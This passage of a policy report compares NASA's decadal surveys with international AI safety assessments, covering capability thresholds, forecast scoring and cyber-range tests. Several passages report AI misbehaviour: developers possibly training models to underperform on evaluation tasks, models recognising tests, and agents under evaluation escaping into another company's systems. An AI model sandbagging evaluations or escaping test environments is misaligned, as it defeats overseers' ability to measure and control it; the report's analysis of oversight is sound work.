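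In July, senators had already proposed $300 million for 2024 instead of the $949 million NASA had requested, according to the space news site Payload. They also threatened to cancel the project unless NASA brought its cost below the survey's estimate, although the committee had attached the opposite instruction to that figure.

Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, decided that a cost of $11 billion and a return date of 2040 were unacceptable for Mars Sample Return, and the agency looked for cheaper designs, according to the Space.com columnist Leonard David. David also reported that in May 2025 the White House proposed ending the project as part of a budget that could cut NASA's science spending by 47 percent. Congress rejected most of that cut. The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget* shows that Congress gave planetary science $2.54 billion for 2026, compared with a request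 of $1.89 billion, and kept several missions that the White House wanted to cancel.

Mars Sample Return was not among them. The budget agreement "does not support the existing Mars Sample Return (MSR) program", as quoted in Universe Today's *NASA's Mars Sample Return Is Dead, Paving The Way For China*. Congress provided $110 million for future Mars missions, partly to preserve technology from the project. Semafor's *NASA won’t bring back Mars sample* (2026) reported the cancellation in January. ESA left in March, according to Space Odyssey Hub's *Mars Sample Return*. The samples are still on Mars, and a later mission could fetch them.

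The rule probably did not change this outcome. An estimate of $11 billion would have alarmed the Senate without any rule, and NASA never received the extra money the committee wanted it to seek. The survey's cost figure may have had more influence, because senators could enforce it as a respectable limit. Congress protected much of the rest of planetary science, which was the rule's purpose, but only by dropping the mission the committee most wanted.

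A mission could also cross the second threshold without getting more expensive, because the division's budget had shrunk. Thirty-five percent of the division's 2026 budget is $889 million, less than NASA requested for the project in 2024.

### Capability thresholds at AI companies

Frontier AI developers use rules of the same form in their safety frameworks, their published policies for handling dangerous capabilities. The trigger is a model capability, such as helping a user make a weapon, and the prescribed change is usually stronger safeguards or a restricted release. The developer itself normally decides whether a model has crossed the threshold.

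Anthropic has two such thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a lower one for weapons that already exist and a higher one for novel weapons. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance.

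A threshold set below the danger point gives early warning only if scores rise gradually. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80 on some test, and a company sets its threshold at 60 to leave a margin. The margin works if scores rise by 10 points between models. If one model scores 55 and the next scores 85, the company learns about the danger only when it already has a dangerous model. That is still useful if the test comes before release, but it leaves no time to develop safeguards. Official cost estimates for Mars Sample Return jumped in a similar way, from $5.3 billion to at least $8 billion, with no estimate in between near the threshold of a 20 percent increase.

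A developer that judges its own model has the same conflict of interest as a mission team that estimates its own costs, so a standing assessment could have someone else make the decision.

### Why the line is hard to draw

The 2011 committee could set a limit of $2.5 billion because it had decided how much of the program Mars should get. Nobody has made the equivalent decision for AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill a million people from 0.1 to 0.2 percent. One official could say that the risk is still tiny, and another that it has doubled. The increase also amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year:

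(0.002 − 0.001) × 1,000,000 = 1,000

All three descriptions are correct, but none of them shows whether the model should be released. That depends on how much risk a society will accept in return for the model's benefits. If no government has decided how much is acceptable, a company that sets a threshold makes that decision for everyone.

Experts also disagree about how to measure the risk. The companies that Bengio and colleagues describe added safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that their models might help novices make biological weapons. But Hong and colleagues tested 153 novices in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026) and found that help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

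These findings are consistent with each other. A company that acts when it can't rule out a danger needs much less evidence than a scientist who wants to show that the danger exists. Trials of this size can also miss large effects when few people succeed. In a hypothetical trial where 5 of 75 people succeeded without AI and 10 of another 75 succeeded with it, the success rate would have doubled, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The models in the real trial are also more than a year old, so its result is weak evidence about current ones.

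### A sample rule for a standing assessment

The rule below is an illustration. No assessment has adopted it, and the numbers are only there to make it specific enough to criticize.

| Part | Illustrative rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | With its safeguards off, an AI model helps novices complete harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen |
| Threshold | Significantly more novices succeed with the model than with an internet search alone |
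| Evidence standard | Two trials by separate teams that the developer doesn't pay. Each has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and a 70 percent chance of detecting a doubled success rate |
| Prescribed change | The assessment moves biological misuse into its top band of risks and advises governments to restrict the model until outsiders have tried and failed to break its safeguards |
| Deadline | 30 days after the second result. If nobody has decided by then, the change takes effect |
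| Responsible body | Seven people whom the assessment appoints in advance, none of them employed by an AI developer |
| If the developer refuses access | The assessment says so publicly after 60 days and advises governments to treat the model as over the threshold |

The prescribed change applies to the assessment's own ranking and advice, because an assessment can't give orders to a company. Unless governments agree beforehand to act on that advice, the rule could end up like the one for Mars Sample Return. The last row covers a refusal to cooperate, which the 2022 planetary committee left out.

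### How the rule could be gamed or misfire

A developer that knew the tasks could train its model to do badly on them while leaving related abilities intact. Keeping the tasks secret would make this harder, but outsiders then couldn't check whether the tasks were sensible. The 30 days start only when there is a valid result, so a developer could also delay them by disputing the second trial's methods. The seven members would need the power to accept a trial over the developer's objections.

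Time is a bigger problem. If about 7 percent of novices succeed without AI, each trial would need nearly 400 participants to meet the evidence standard. Recruiting and supervising that many people could take months, and the developer may release a better model in the meantime. If anyone can download the model, a restriction would also come too late, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

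The comparison could also become misleading. Search engines increasingly include AI answers, so the internet-only group would get better at the tasks too, and the measured difference could shrink even as the danger grew. Comparing against a fixed success rate from before such tools were common would avoid this, but the two groups would then have worked under different conditions.

The most basic choice is between false alarms and missed dangers. If the assessment tested 40 harmless models a year and acted on one positive trial each, it would raise two false alarms a year on average. If it required two positive trials with unrelated errors, it would raise about one in ten years. But two trials that each have a 70 percent chance of detecting a dangerous model have only a 49 percent chance of both detecting it:

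0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49

The stricter rule would therefore miss about half of the models it was meant to catch. A two-stage rule would do better. One positive trial out of two could trigger a modest, temporary measure, such as closer monitoring of the model's users, and two positives could trigger the full restriction. The first stage would catch 91 percent of the dangerous models but would also raise about four false alarms a year.

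## Following up past recommendations

A decision rule is only useful if somebody later checks whether the agency followed it. The survey committee has disbanded by then, so a midterm assessment committee checks about halfway through the decade, and standing committees check in the years around it. The next survey committee then has to decide what to do about recommended projects that have not been built.

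### Midterm assessments

The legal basis for midterm assessments is section 301 of the NASA Authorization Act of 2005 (Public Law 109-155), which requires the National Academy of Sciences to review the performance of each NASA science division every five years. By March 1 each year, NASA must also report to two congressional committees on what outside reviewers found and what it did in response. The section doesn't mention decadal surveys, but the Academies judge each division against its field's survey.

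NASA requests each assessment, and the Academies appoint a new committee to write it. Officials from the agency, Congress and the White House brief the members. According to the National Academies, the first four committees had much the same instructions. They had to judge how well NASA's program matched the survey's goals, how much progress it had made, and how it could get the most science from its actual budget. They could not change the survey's scientific priorities or recommended missions.

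Barring midterm reviews from changing a survey's priorities keeps scientists whose proposals lost from reopening the ranking. It also means that a review committee can find that a mission is years behind schedule but can't advise NASA to replace it with a better one. Earth scientists have loosened this limit for their next survey, whose midterm review will be able to adjust priorities.

The early planetary and solar assessments graded NASA. Grades are easy to read, but a budget official who sees a low one can't tell whether the program needs more money or deserves less. If a committee uses grades, the National Academies now advise it to explain what response each grade calls for.

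### Lost satellites and missing money

The National Research Council's *Earth Science and Applications from Space* (2012) followed up the 2007 Earth science survey. The 2007 committee had based its plan on satellites that NASA was already developing, but by 2012 much of that planned fleet had been lost or canceled. The Orbiting Carbon Observatory crashed in February 2009 and the Glory satellite in March 2011. Both were launched on the Taurus XL, a rocket that had failed in three of its last four launches. NASA decided to rebuild the carbon observatory, which left less money for new missions. Three of the other satellites in the plan were working by early 2012 and two were still under construction, but NASA had canceled a second spacecraft for measuring rainfall.

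The budget was the biggest problem. Funding for NASA's Earth science division fell from about $2 billion a year in the late 1990s, in 2006 dollars, to about $1.3 billion in 2007. The survey committee asked for a return to $2 billion. Five years later, projected budgets were still below $1.5 billion, at least a quarter less than the plan needed. Congress and the White House had also given NASA extra work, such as a $150 million heat sensor for a Landsat satellite, without enough money to pay for it.

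The survey committee had wanted three groups of missions in orbit by 2020, but the National Research Council found that NASA's budget wouldn't be enough to complete even the first group by then. Two of the four missions in that group had entered development, and the other two no longer had launch dates.

NASA was responsible for some of the delay. The survey committee included rough cost estimates to show the missions' relative sizes, and hoped NASA would use them to resist cost growth. The head of the Earth science division dismissed them as too optimistic. Design teams had no firm cost limits, and some may have drawn on the panels' longer wish lists. One group of specialists pressed for a more capable version of ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice, and nobody weighed how this would affect missions for other specialists. NASA did better with cheaper recommendations, such as a new line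 of small missions chosen by competition.

The assessment also forecast that the number of American Earth science missions would fall from 23 in 2012 to 6 in 2020 if NASA launched only the missions with approved budgets and existing satellites lasted as long as their operators expected. This proved far too pessimistic. Six NASA missions launched between 2013 and 2018 were working in 2020, as were much older satellites such as Terra and Aqua. But the forecast was conditional, and the warning may have helped some of the new missions get funded. Any forecast meant to prevent what it describes is hard to check for this reason.

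The committee was right about the pace. By the end of 2020, NASA had launched only two missions from the survey's list, a soil moisture mission and ICESat-2. A revised version of a radar mission from the list's first group launched in July 2025.

### The rules NASA didn't follow

The next Earth science survey came out in 2018, and the National Academies published its midterm assessment, *Thriving on Our Changing Planet*, in 2024. Progress was again slow, and the budget was again part of the reason. It had stayed roughly flat after inflation, while the pandemic, rising prices and delays made missions more expensive. But this committee also put much of the blame on NASA, which had not followed the survey's decision rules for tight budgets.

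The survey committee had expected $3.4 billion to become available for new missions through 2027 as older projects finished, but older missions and data systems used most of it. NASA's plans included very little money for new missions from the survey before 2023, five years after its release. NASA had also decided on a much more ambitious Landsat program, with three satellites and more than twice as many color bands, without asking the Academies how this would affect everything else.

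The clearest case concerned two missions, one to study particles in the air and the other clouds and rain. The survey committee had capped each at $800 million and specified cheaper alternatives in case they cost too much: the first mission's measurements would go into a competition for smaller spacecraft, and the second mission would use a simpler radar. According to the National Academies, NASA instead combined the two, had a team consider well over 100 designs, and arrived at two large missions that went beyond the survey's objectives.

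These rules were better than most because they specified a price and a change to make, and it was obvious who had to decide. NASA still didn't apply them. A precise rule makes it easier to see that an agency has departed from the advice, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop the agency from doing so.

The committee also found that NASA had kept studying missions in the hope of larger budgets instead of starting the ones it could afford. The survey committee had put competitions for medium-sized missions ahead of large missions if money was short, but NASA didn't hold the first such competition until 2023, for launches planned in 2030 and 2032. One exception to the delays was a pair of satellites that NASA is building with Germany to track the movement of water and ice.

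It is hard to know how much the assessment affected NASA's decisions. In March 2024, as the committee was finishing its work, the White House published a budget request that altered NASA's plans in many of the ways the committee was about to recommend. The committee kept its recommendations and added notes comparing them with the request. If NASA later did what the committee advised, the assessment may not have been the cause.

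### The astronomy review now forming

The review of the 2021 astronomy survey is at a much earlier stage. On June 29, 2026, NASA's *Call for Experts* (2026) invited suggestions for a committee of about 15 people, due two weeks later. The National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey Pathways to Discovery* lists the study as "in formation". The survey came out in late 2021, so its first five years are nearly over, and the review's findings will probably not appear before 2027.

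The committee will judge how well the programs of NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy match the survey "in the context of the Agencies' current strategic priorities and budgets". This is fair to managers, who can't spend more than their budgets allow. But an agency whose political leaders have abandoned half of the survey could look fairly well aligned with it. The committee could avoid this by publishing two comparisons, one with the original plan and one with what the budget allowed.

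### Standing committees

Between surveys and midterm assessments, agencies can consult the Academies' standing committees. The Space Studies Board, which runs the space science surveys, has six. Five match the survey fields, and the sixth deals with keeping spacecraft from contaminating other worlds.

A standing committee doesn't normally issue recommendations itself. If an agency wants formal advice, the standing committee helps it draft the question, and the Academies then appoint a separate group to answer it. This can take a long time, but an agency can also ask for a short letter report or a workshop.

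By tradition, a field's standing committee stops work while a new survey is under way, partly so that agencies don't receive conflicting advice. Astronomy's 2010 survey came out in August of that year, but the standing committee did not start again until February 2012. Two requests for advice came during that gap. Within weeks of the release, the White House science office asked how the survey's top-ranked telescope, now called Roman, would fit with Euclid, a similar European mission. A year later, NASA asked for a review of its plan to join Euclid. The National Academies managed to answer both requests but put this down largely to lucky circumstances. They saw no reason why a standing committee couldn't keep working during a survey if it dealt only with the existing program.

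A more basic weakness of standing committees is that they depend on agencies to consult them. In 2022 an independent board told NASA to consult the Earth science committee before departing from the survey. NASA agreed, but promised only to ask for a review as part of the next midterm assessment. In that assessment, the National Academies found that NASA had not sought the committee's guidance on its budget problems.

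### Projects that nobody built

When a new survey begins, some of the last one's recommendations have usually not been carried out. The first five astronomy surveys assumed that these projects would go ahead, so a recommendation stayed valid until somebody acted on it. In 2010, however, the sponsors required projects to compete again if NASA had not formally started them or the National Science Foundation had not begun to build them.

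Several projects lost, the best known being the Space Interferometry Mission, which NASA had already spent a good deal of money developing but had never formally started. The Terrestrial Planet Finder, another proposed search for Earth-like planets, also dropped out of the program. Among the projects that survived, a wide-field telescope in Chile ranked first among large ground-based projects and released its first images in 2025 as the Rubin Observatory. Astronomers reworked an X-ray mission with foreign partners, and the new version ranked fourth among large space projects but was never built.

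Other fields have handled unfinished projects differently. The 2007 Earth science committee assumed that NASA would finish its existing projects, and launch failures and budget cuts then undermined both the old plan and the new one. Planetary scientists discussed leftover missions in 2011 but didn't evaluate them the way they evaluated new ones. The instructions for the 2013 solar physics survey called for a "clean slate".

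Making old projects compete again seems right, because a promise from ten years ago is a poor reason to build something when newer technology could do the job better. But it also lets an agency that dislikes a recommended project delay the formal start until the next survey, when the project may lose. The scientists who supported the first survey because it ranked their projects highly then have less reason to trust the second.

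The National Academies advise committees to list the projects they rejected, with reasons, because supporters may otherwise think a project was overlooked. In 2015, they also thought that agencies were better placed than a survey committee to decide when to shut down a telescope or spacecraft already in use. The 2021 astronomy survey nevertheless recommended shutting down the flying telescope SOFIA, and NASA followed the recommendation.

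### How much of a survey gets done

Looking at a survey's top-priority recommendations separately from the rest is more useful than calculating one overall completion rate. A single rate would mean little, because the same survey can recommend both a telescope costing billions and a small increase in research grants.

| Survey | Favored mission | Launch | Years after the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
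| Astronomy, 2001 | James Webb Space Telescope | December 2021 | 20 |
| Earth science, 2007 | Soil moisture satellite, in the first group | January 2015 | 8 |
| Astronomy, 2010 | Roman Space Telescope | August 2026 | 16 |
| Planetary science, 2011 | Mars rover Perseverance | July 2020 | 9 |

All four reached space, although the two telescopes arrived well after their decade had ended. Lower-ranked projects have done worse. By 2015 only the highest priorities of the 2010 astronomy survey had started. Thomas (2016), in *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy*, described the cause as a key theme of that survey's midterm review: increasingly expensive top projects were producing outstanding results but leaving less money for medium-sized ones. A high rank therefore seems to protect a project well, partly at the expense of the projects below it.

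Most surveys planned more than agencies could carry out, partly because committees were wary of asking for too little and partly because the agencies' own figures were too high. NASA gives each committee an estimate of the money available for new missions, but *Kennel*, a 2013 SpacePolicyOnline article about a workshop on the surveys, reports that the actual amounts were much lower because existing projects overran or NASA's whole budget was tight. Some scientists wondered whether two years of unpaid work had been worthwhile. Charles Kennel, who chaired the Space Studies Board, thought it was, and noted that nobody at the workshop wanted to abolish the surveys.

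An overlong list isn't always a mistake. If money runs out after the third project, the agency has still built the three that scientists wanted most, and it knows what to do next if the budget grows. It does harm when projects depend on each other, or when foreign partners and young researchers plan around something that will probably never be built. A follow-up review should therefore judge what an agency achieved against both the money it received and the original list.

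### Did the surveys protect NASA science in 2025 and 2026?

Since 2010, the law has required NASA to "take into account the current decadal surveys" when it submits its budget request. The White House still proposed deep science cuts in May 2025, most of which Congress rejected.

The surveys probably helped, because they gave lawmakers a respectable reason to refuse the cuts. But the one project Congress didn't save, Mars Sample Return, would have been among the last to be cut if Congress had followed the planetary survey's priorities. Public campaigns and jobs in lawmakers' districts could also explain why Congress saved the other projects, and the budget figures can't separate these influences from that of the surveys.

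Congress had defended survey missions before. At the 2019 House hearing that SpacePolicyOnline covered, Chelle Gentemann, who co-chaired the Academies' standing committee on Earth science, said that the administration was trying to end two missions from the 2007 survey. One of them was PACE, a satellite that studies the ocean and atmosphere. But in 2012 the National Research Council had listed PACE among the climate missions that the administration at the time added to NASA's program, and said these additions strained the budget. PACE served some of the survey's goals, so Gentemann had some basis for linking it to the survey, but that link was clearly also useful for defending the mission's funding.

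PACE reached orbit in 2024 and Roman in 2026, after Congress refused to cancel either. This suggests that the surveys help defend the total budget and projects already being built, but do less to make politicians follow the ranking.

### Why advice needs somebody to act on it

The 2007 Earth science survey contained two kinds of advice, with very different results. NASA took responsibility for the recommendations addressed to it. It had asked for the survey, its Earth science director told the Senate that the survey would be the "primary guide" for choosing missions, and in October 2009 the agency replied to the recommendations in writing. In 2012, the assessors could compare that reply with NASA's budget and launch dates to find where the plan had failed.

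The survey committee had also urged the executive branch as a whole to develop a national strategy for observing Earth from space. Several agencies would have had to agree on the strategy, and none was responsible for producing it. Five years later, the National Research Council reported that this key recommendation remained unfulfilled. The lack of a responsible agency may not be the only reason, since a strategy across agencies is harder to arrange than a satellite project within one. But it also meant that Congress had nobody to call to a hearing to explain the delay.

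Having an owner isn't enough, as the 2024 assessment showed. It does mean that somebody has to answer for ignoring the advice.

The International AI Safety Report and the UN's AI panel have no agency that plays the role NASA plays for decadal surveys. Governments asked for both, but none has agreed to account for what it does with the findings. This wouldn't be hard to change for gaps in the evidence, because a research funder can take on a question without accepting a policy recommendation. A funder could volunteer to work on one of the seven areas that the UN panel listed as uncertain, and report back each year.

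### Checking five statements from the 2025 AI Safety Report

Even if an assessment makes no recommendations, people can later check its forecasts, its descriptions of what AI systems can do, and the gaps in evidence it identifies. The table paraphrases five statements from the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025. It compares them with the 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues and with later events.

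| January 2025 | February 2026 edition | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly | Much the same range, for the years to 2030 | By July 2026, the UN panel cited software tasks doubling in length every four to seven months |
| AI could do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium difficulty, and state-sponsored groups were exploring its use | More evidence of AI in real cyberattacks | In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws |
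| AI sometimes planned biological weapons production better than experts with internet access, but a real attempt would still need much expertise and many resources | Several companies added safeguards because tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to novices | A laboratory trial found no significant benefit to novices from mid-2025 models |
| Existing AI could not escape human control, and experts disagreed about the next several years | A section on loss of control | In September 2026 the UN panel found that the main conditions for loss of control had occurred together in a real system |
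| Safety tests often missed dangers because test conditions differ from real use | Testing had become harder, because models more often recognized tests | In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into another company's systems |

No outcome could have contradicted the statement about the pace of progress, so it can't count as a success. It reasonably described how far experts disagreed, but a reader in 2025 could not have used it to plan.

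The statement on cybersecurity was accurate when it appeared but out of date about 15 months later. A minister who relied on it in the summer of 2026 would have badly underestimated the danger.

The companies' precautions and the trial of older models still leave it unclear how much a current model would help an untrained person develop biological weapons.

The statement on loss of control described the systems of early 2025, so an incident with newer systems doesn't refute it. The incident also doesn't settle the experts' disagreement about the future. But nobody should repeat the statement's reassuring first half as a claim about AI in general without giving its date.

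The judgment on safety tests held up best. The 2026 edition confirmed the problem and added a new reason for it. In the July incident, agents got out of the test environment and into the real world. This was a different weakness from the concern in the first edition, which was that tests were too unlike real-world conditions.

The 2026 edition's page on recent developments covers cyberattacks, biological weapons and testing but doesn't compare them with the earlier judgments, so readers have to do that themselves. Findings on dropped subjects, such as privacy, are even harder to trace. The Space Interferometry Mission, by contrast, was dropped only after it lost a competition.

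### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts are easier to check when they give a date and a probability. The more specific scenarios in the 2026 edition improve on "slow to extremely rapid". The Brier score, a standard way to grade such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a panel gives each of ten events an 80 percent chance and eight of them happen. Its average score is

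(8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 2 × (0.8 − 0)²) ÷ 10 = 0.16

A panel that said 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so the first panel's forecasts were at least somewhat informative. But ten forecasts are too few to show much, and this method is nearly useless for rare catastrophes. A panel that gives a disaster a 1 percent chance each year will usually score well whether the true chance is 0.1 or 5 percent.

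Forecasts of harm also need a record of their assumptions. The 2012 forecast about Earth satellites assumed that NASA would approve no further missions, and it looks much less accurate to a reader who forgets this. Similarly, if an AI panel predicts more cyberattacks under current policies, it isn't proven wrong if governments change those policies and the attacks don't come.

### What a public register would contain

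A 2005 Act of Congress already requires something similar for NASA's larger projects. NASA must publish a starting estimate of the cost and schedule for each project above $250 million and explain any changes in later reports. The first report also names the person who must give notice if costs are likely to rise by 15 percent or a milestone is likely to slip by six months. An AI assessment could keep the same kind of record for its main findings. The sample entry below uses the 2025 statement on cybersecurity, but no such record exists and some of the details are invented.

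| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Finding, with edition and date | AI can do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium difficulty (January 2025) |
| Type | Description of current systems |
| Evidence and confidence | The tests the writers relied on, with medium confidence |
| Assumptions | Models available at the end of 2024 |
| What would change the finding | Independent testers find that a model can do tasks that only experts could do before |
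| Person responsible | The lead writer of the chapter on misuse |
| Who should respond, and their reply | A national cybersecurity agency, no reply yet |
| Status | Overtaken in April 2026, pending independent tests |
| Reason for the status | Anthropic's announcement about Claude Mythos Preview |
| What readers should do | Stop relying on this finding and use the newer entry |

Without the last field, a grade of "overtaken" could lead one reader to ignore the risk and another to panic about it. The register would also need separate labels for findings that later evidence has confirmed or contradicted, for open questions, and for subjects the writers have dropped.

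Someone other than the writers should keep the register, since authors are seldom the best judges of their own mistakes. Bengio leads both international assessments, so having one check the other wouldn't be enough. A university or a national academy could keep the register with a small staff. The keeper should choose the entries as soon as an edition comes out, before anyone knows how they will turn out. If the writers chose them later, they would be tempted to pick the findings that had proved correct.

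## Publication cycles and the speed of AI

The first International AI Safety Report's description of what AI could do in cybersecurity went out of date in about 15 months. Scientists expect a decadal survey to last ten years, and most of its content does. How often an assessment has to be published depends on how fast its subject changes, and some parts of an AI assessment go out of date much faster than others.

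### Why ten years suits space science

The space missions favored by four surveys took between 8 and 20 years to launch, and a spacecraft going to the outer planets then flies for years before it collects any data there. NASA may have to pay for such a mission over several decades and keep enough of the mission's scientists and engineers to run it on arrival. If astronomers ranked proposed telescopes every three years, NASA would receive several new rankings before it finished building the top choice from the first.

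The main questions change slowly too. The National Academies found that a field's scientific priorities correlate highly from one survey to the next. A survey takes 18 to 24 months, so on a ten-year cycle one is under way for up to a fifth of the time. On a five-year cycle that would rise to two-fifths, largely to reach similar conclusions.

However, discoveries don't follow the survey schedule. Astronomers found evidence that the universe's expansion is accelerating in 1998, during work on the 2001 survey. That evidence could not influence a ranking until 2010, when the next committee put the Roman telescope first, partly because it could study the acceleration. Roman launched in August 2026, 28 years after the discovery. The universe hadn't changed in the meantime, so astronomers can still make the measurements they wanted.

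### Budgets that go out of date during a survey

Budgets change faster than the science. Each year the White House budget office prepares the president's request for the coming year and provisional figures for the following four. Because of the blackout period, a survey committee often can't see these plans until the White House releases them. The Academies add a second blackout, in which the committee has settled its main recommendations but can't discuss them with the agencies for several months because the report is still under review.

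A committee may therefore plan for a budget that the White House is about to cut, as the planetary committee did in 2011. Meanwhile, NASA has to argue for next year's money but cannot cite what its scientists are about to recommend. The National Academies expect science budgets to fluctuate by as much as 20 percent over a few years.

The Academies don't think this ruins a survey, because a ten-year plan doesn't depend much on the next one or two budgets and decision rules can cover modest changes. They also suggest doing more preparation before a survey officially starts, although they doubt that anyone can shorten the survey itself by much.

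AI assessors also have to work without some current information, because developers often keep a new model's abilities confidential until they release it. A committee that finishes its draft in October may be describing models that companies replace in November. Survey committees can plan around a division's average budget over several years, but an average of past AI capabilities would be a poor guide to the next model.

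### The Earth scientists' early warning

Of the 11 space science surveys published between 1964 and 2013, only the 2007 Earth science survey produced an interim report, which warned about environmental satellites. The survey committee first met in August 2004. Its sponsors and Congress asked for early advice almost immediately, and the committee published the interim report in April 2005, about two years before the full survey.

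The committee could publish this warning after eight months because it was about the existing satellites and didn't require ranking future missions. Waiting would also have done more harm than in astronomy. Earth scientists need continuous records of things like sea temperature, and nobody can go back and measure a missed year.

The warning had mixed results. Co-chair Berrien Moore thinks its unusually strong language made politicians pay attention to the survey that followed. But in 2007 the committee reported that tight budgets and problems at the agencies had "greatly exacerbated" the risk since the interim report, and Moore says the budget started to recover only after the full survey. Congress made little use of the two extra years that early publication gave it to act.

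### What the doubling rate means for a survey

The doubling time of four to seven months that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites for software tasks can be projected over a whole survey. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every *d* months, its growth over *t* months is

growth = 2^(t ÷ d)

The table applies this to the timetable of a decadal survey. The middle column uses METR's revised estimate, published in January 2026, of 4.3 months for the period since 2023. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to 2024, was about seven months.

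| Period | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4.3 months | Every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 3.3 times | 6.9 times | 8 times |
| A 24-month survey | 11 times | 48 times | 64 times |
| Five years, until a midterm assessment | 380 times | 16,000 times | 33,000 times |

The differences between the columns are a bigger problem for planners than the growth itself. After one year the fastest and slowest projections differ by a factor of 2.4, and after five years by a factor of 86. At the start of 2026, the best model METR had tested succeeded roughly half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person about five hours. Five years of growth at the slow rate would extend that to tasks that take a person about one working year, and five years at the fast rate would extend it to 82 working years. Nobody has a set of 82-year tasks to test a model on, so the measure would stop working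 long before the midterm assessment.

The measure also has limits today. The length of a task is the time a person needs for it, not the time the AI takes. The five-hour figure is for a success rate of about 50 percent, which is too low for most practical uses. The second Safety Report's figure for tasks that AI agents could complete reliably was half an hour, a tenth as long. METR's tasks are about software, so they are weak evidence about AI's abilities in biology or persuasion. METR has also added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, so its old and new estimates aren't perfectly comparable.

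A model that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, partly because harm also depends on how many people use it, and that number can change quickly too. The UN panel notes that the World Wide Web took about 15 years to bring the internet to a billion users, while ChatGPT reached 100 million in two months.

### From a small network to a hardened one

The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests measure something closer to an actual danger. An AI model has to carry out a whole attack on its own in a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) recounts the institute's April 2026 report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network.

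The institute then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weakness deliberately left for the model to find, so a model could get in only through one that the builders had missed.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the test. Its successor GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

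Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that in this test the institute had switched off the model's safeguards against cyber misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could use the model to break into a well-defended company, but it does show that models had become much better at attacking networks within about seven months. All of this happened after the February 2026 edition of the Safety Report, so anyone who relied on that edition in December would have missed it.

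The institute's forecasts also went out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024 and requiring an 80 percent success rate. In three months, the projected growth over one year had therefore risen from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the revised trend.

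New capabilities also spread within months. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two models that anyone can download, performed about as well on its cyber tests as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The institute cautions that downloadable models may not match the most recent jumps in capability as quickly. If they do, a capability that an annual report attributes to a few restricted models could be available to everyone before the next edition.

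### Updates, briefs and incident reports

The Safety Report's team published two short updates between its first two full editions. The first, in October 2025, covered new capabilities and the biological and cyber risks that came with them. The second, *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), covered safeguards. It found that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time, and that the number of companies with published safety frameworks had more than doubled within the year, to at least 12. Thirteen people wrote this update, compared with more than 30 for the next full edition.

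Dividing the subject this way made each update shorter, but the timing was poor. The first update came out more than eight months after the January 2025 edition. The second followed on November 25, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025), and the next full edition came out the following February. If the two updates had been evenly spaced, governments would never have waited much more than four months for new findings.

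The UN panel publishes thematic briefs when an event seems to call for one. Its first brief came out 7 to 12 weeks after the Hugging Face incident and less than a month after METR's investigation. That is fast for a body of 40 people. But because events determine the subjects, gradual changes, such as a steady fall in the cost of an attack, may never prompt a brief.

State laws set much shorter deadlines for developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These reports go to state authorities, so an international assessment would need an agreement to see them. The laws also cover incidents rather than capabilities. OpenAI presumably would not have had to report GPT-6.2 Astra's success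 against a simulated network, because it harmed nobody.

The table shows how old the evidence was, or could be, when it reached readers. Its age is measured from different starting points because few assessments give an exact cutoff date for evidence.

| Publication | Starting point | Published or due | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 planetary survey | First full draft, September 2010 | March 7, 2011 | About six months |
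| First full Safety Report | End of writing, December 5, 2024 | January 29, 2025 | Eight weeks |
| UN panel's first thematic brief | Incident in July 2026 | September 21, 2026 | 7 to 12 weeks |
| Zero Energy results | Last test of GPT-6.2 Astra, November 13, 2026 | December 1, 2026 | 18 days |
| Incident report in California | The incident | Deadline in SB 53 | 15 days |
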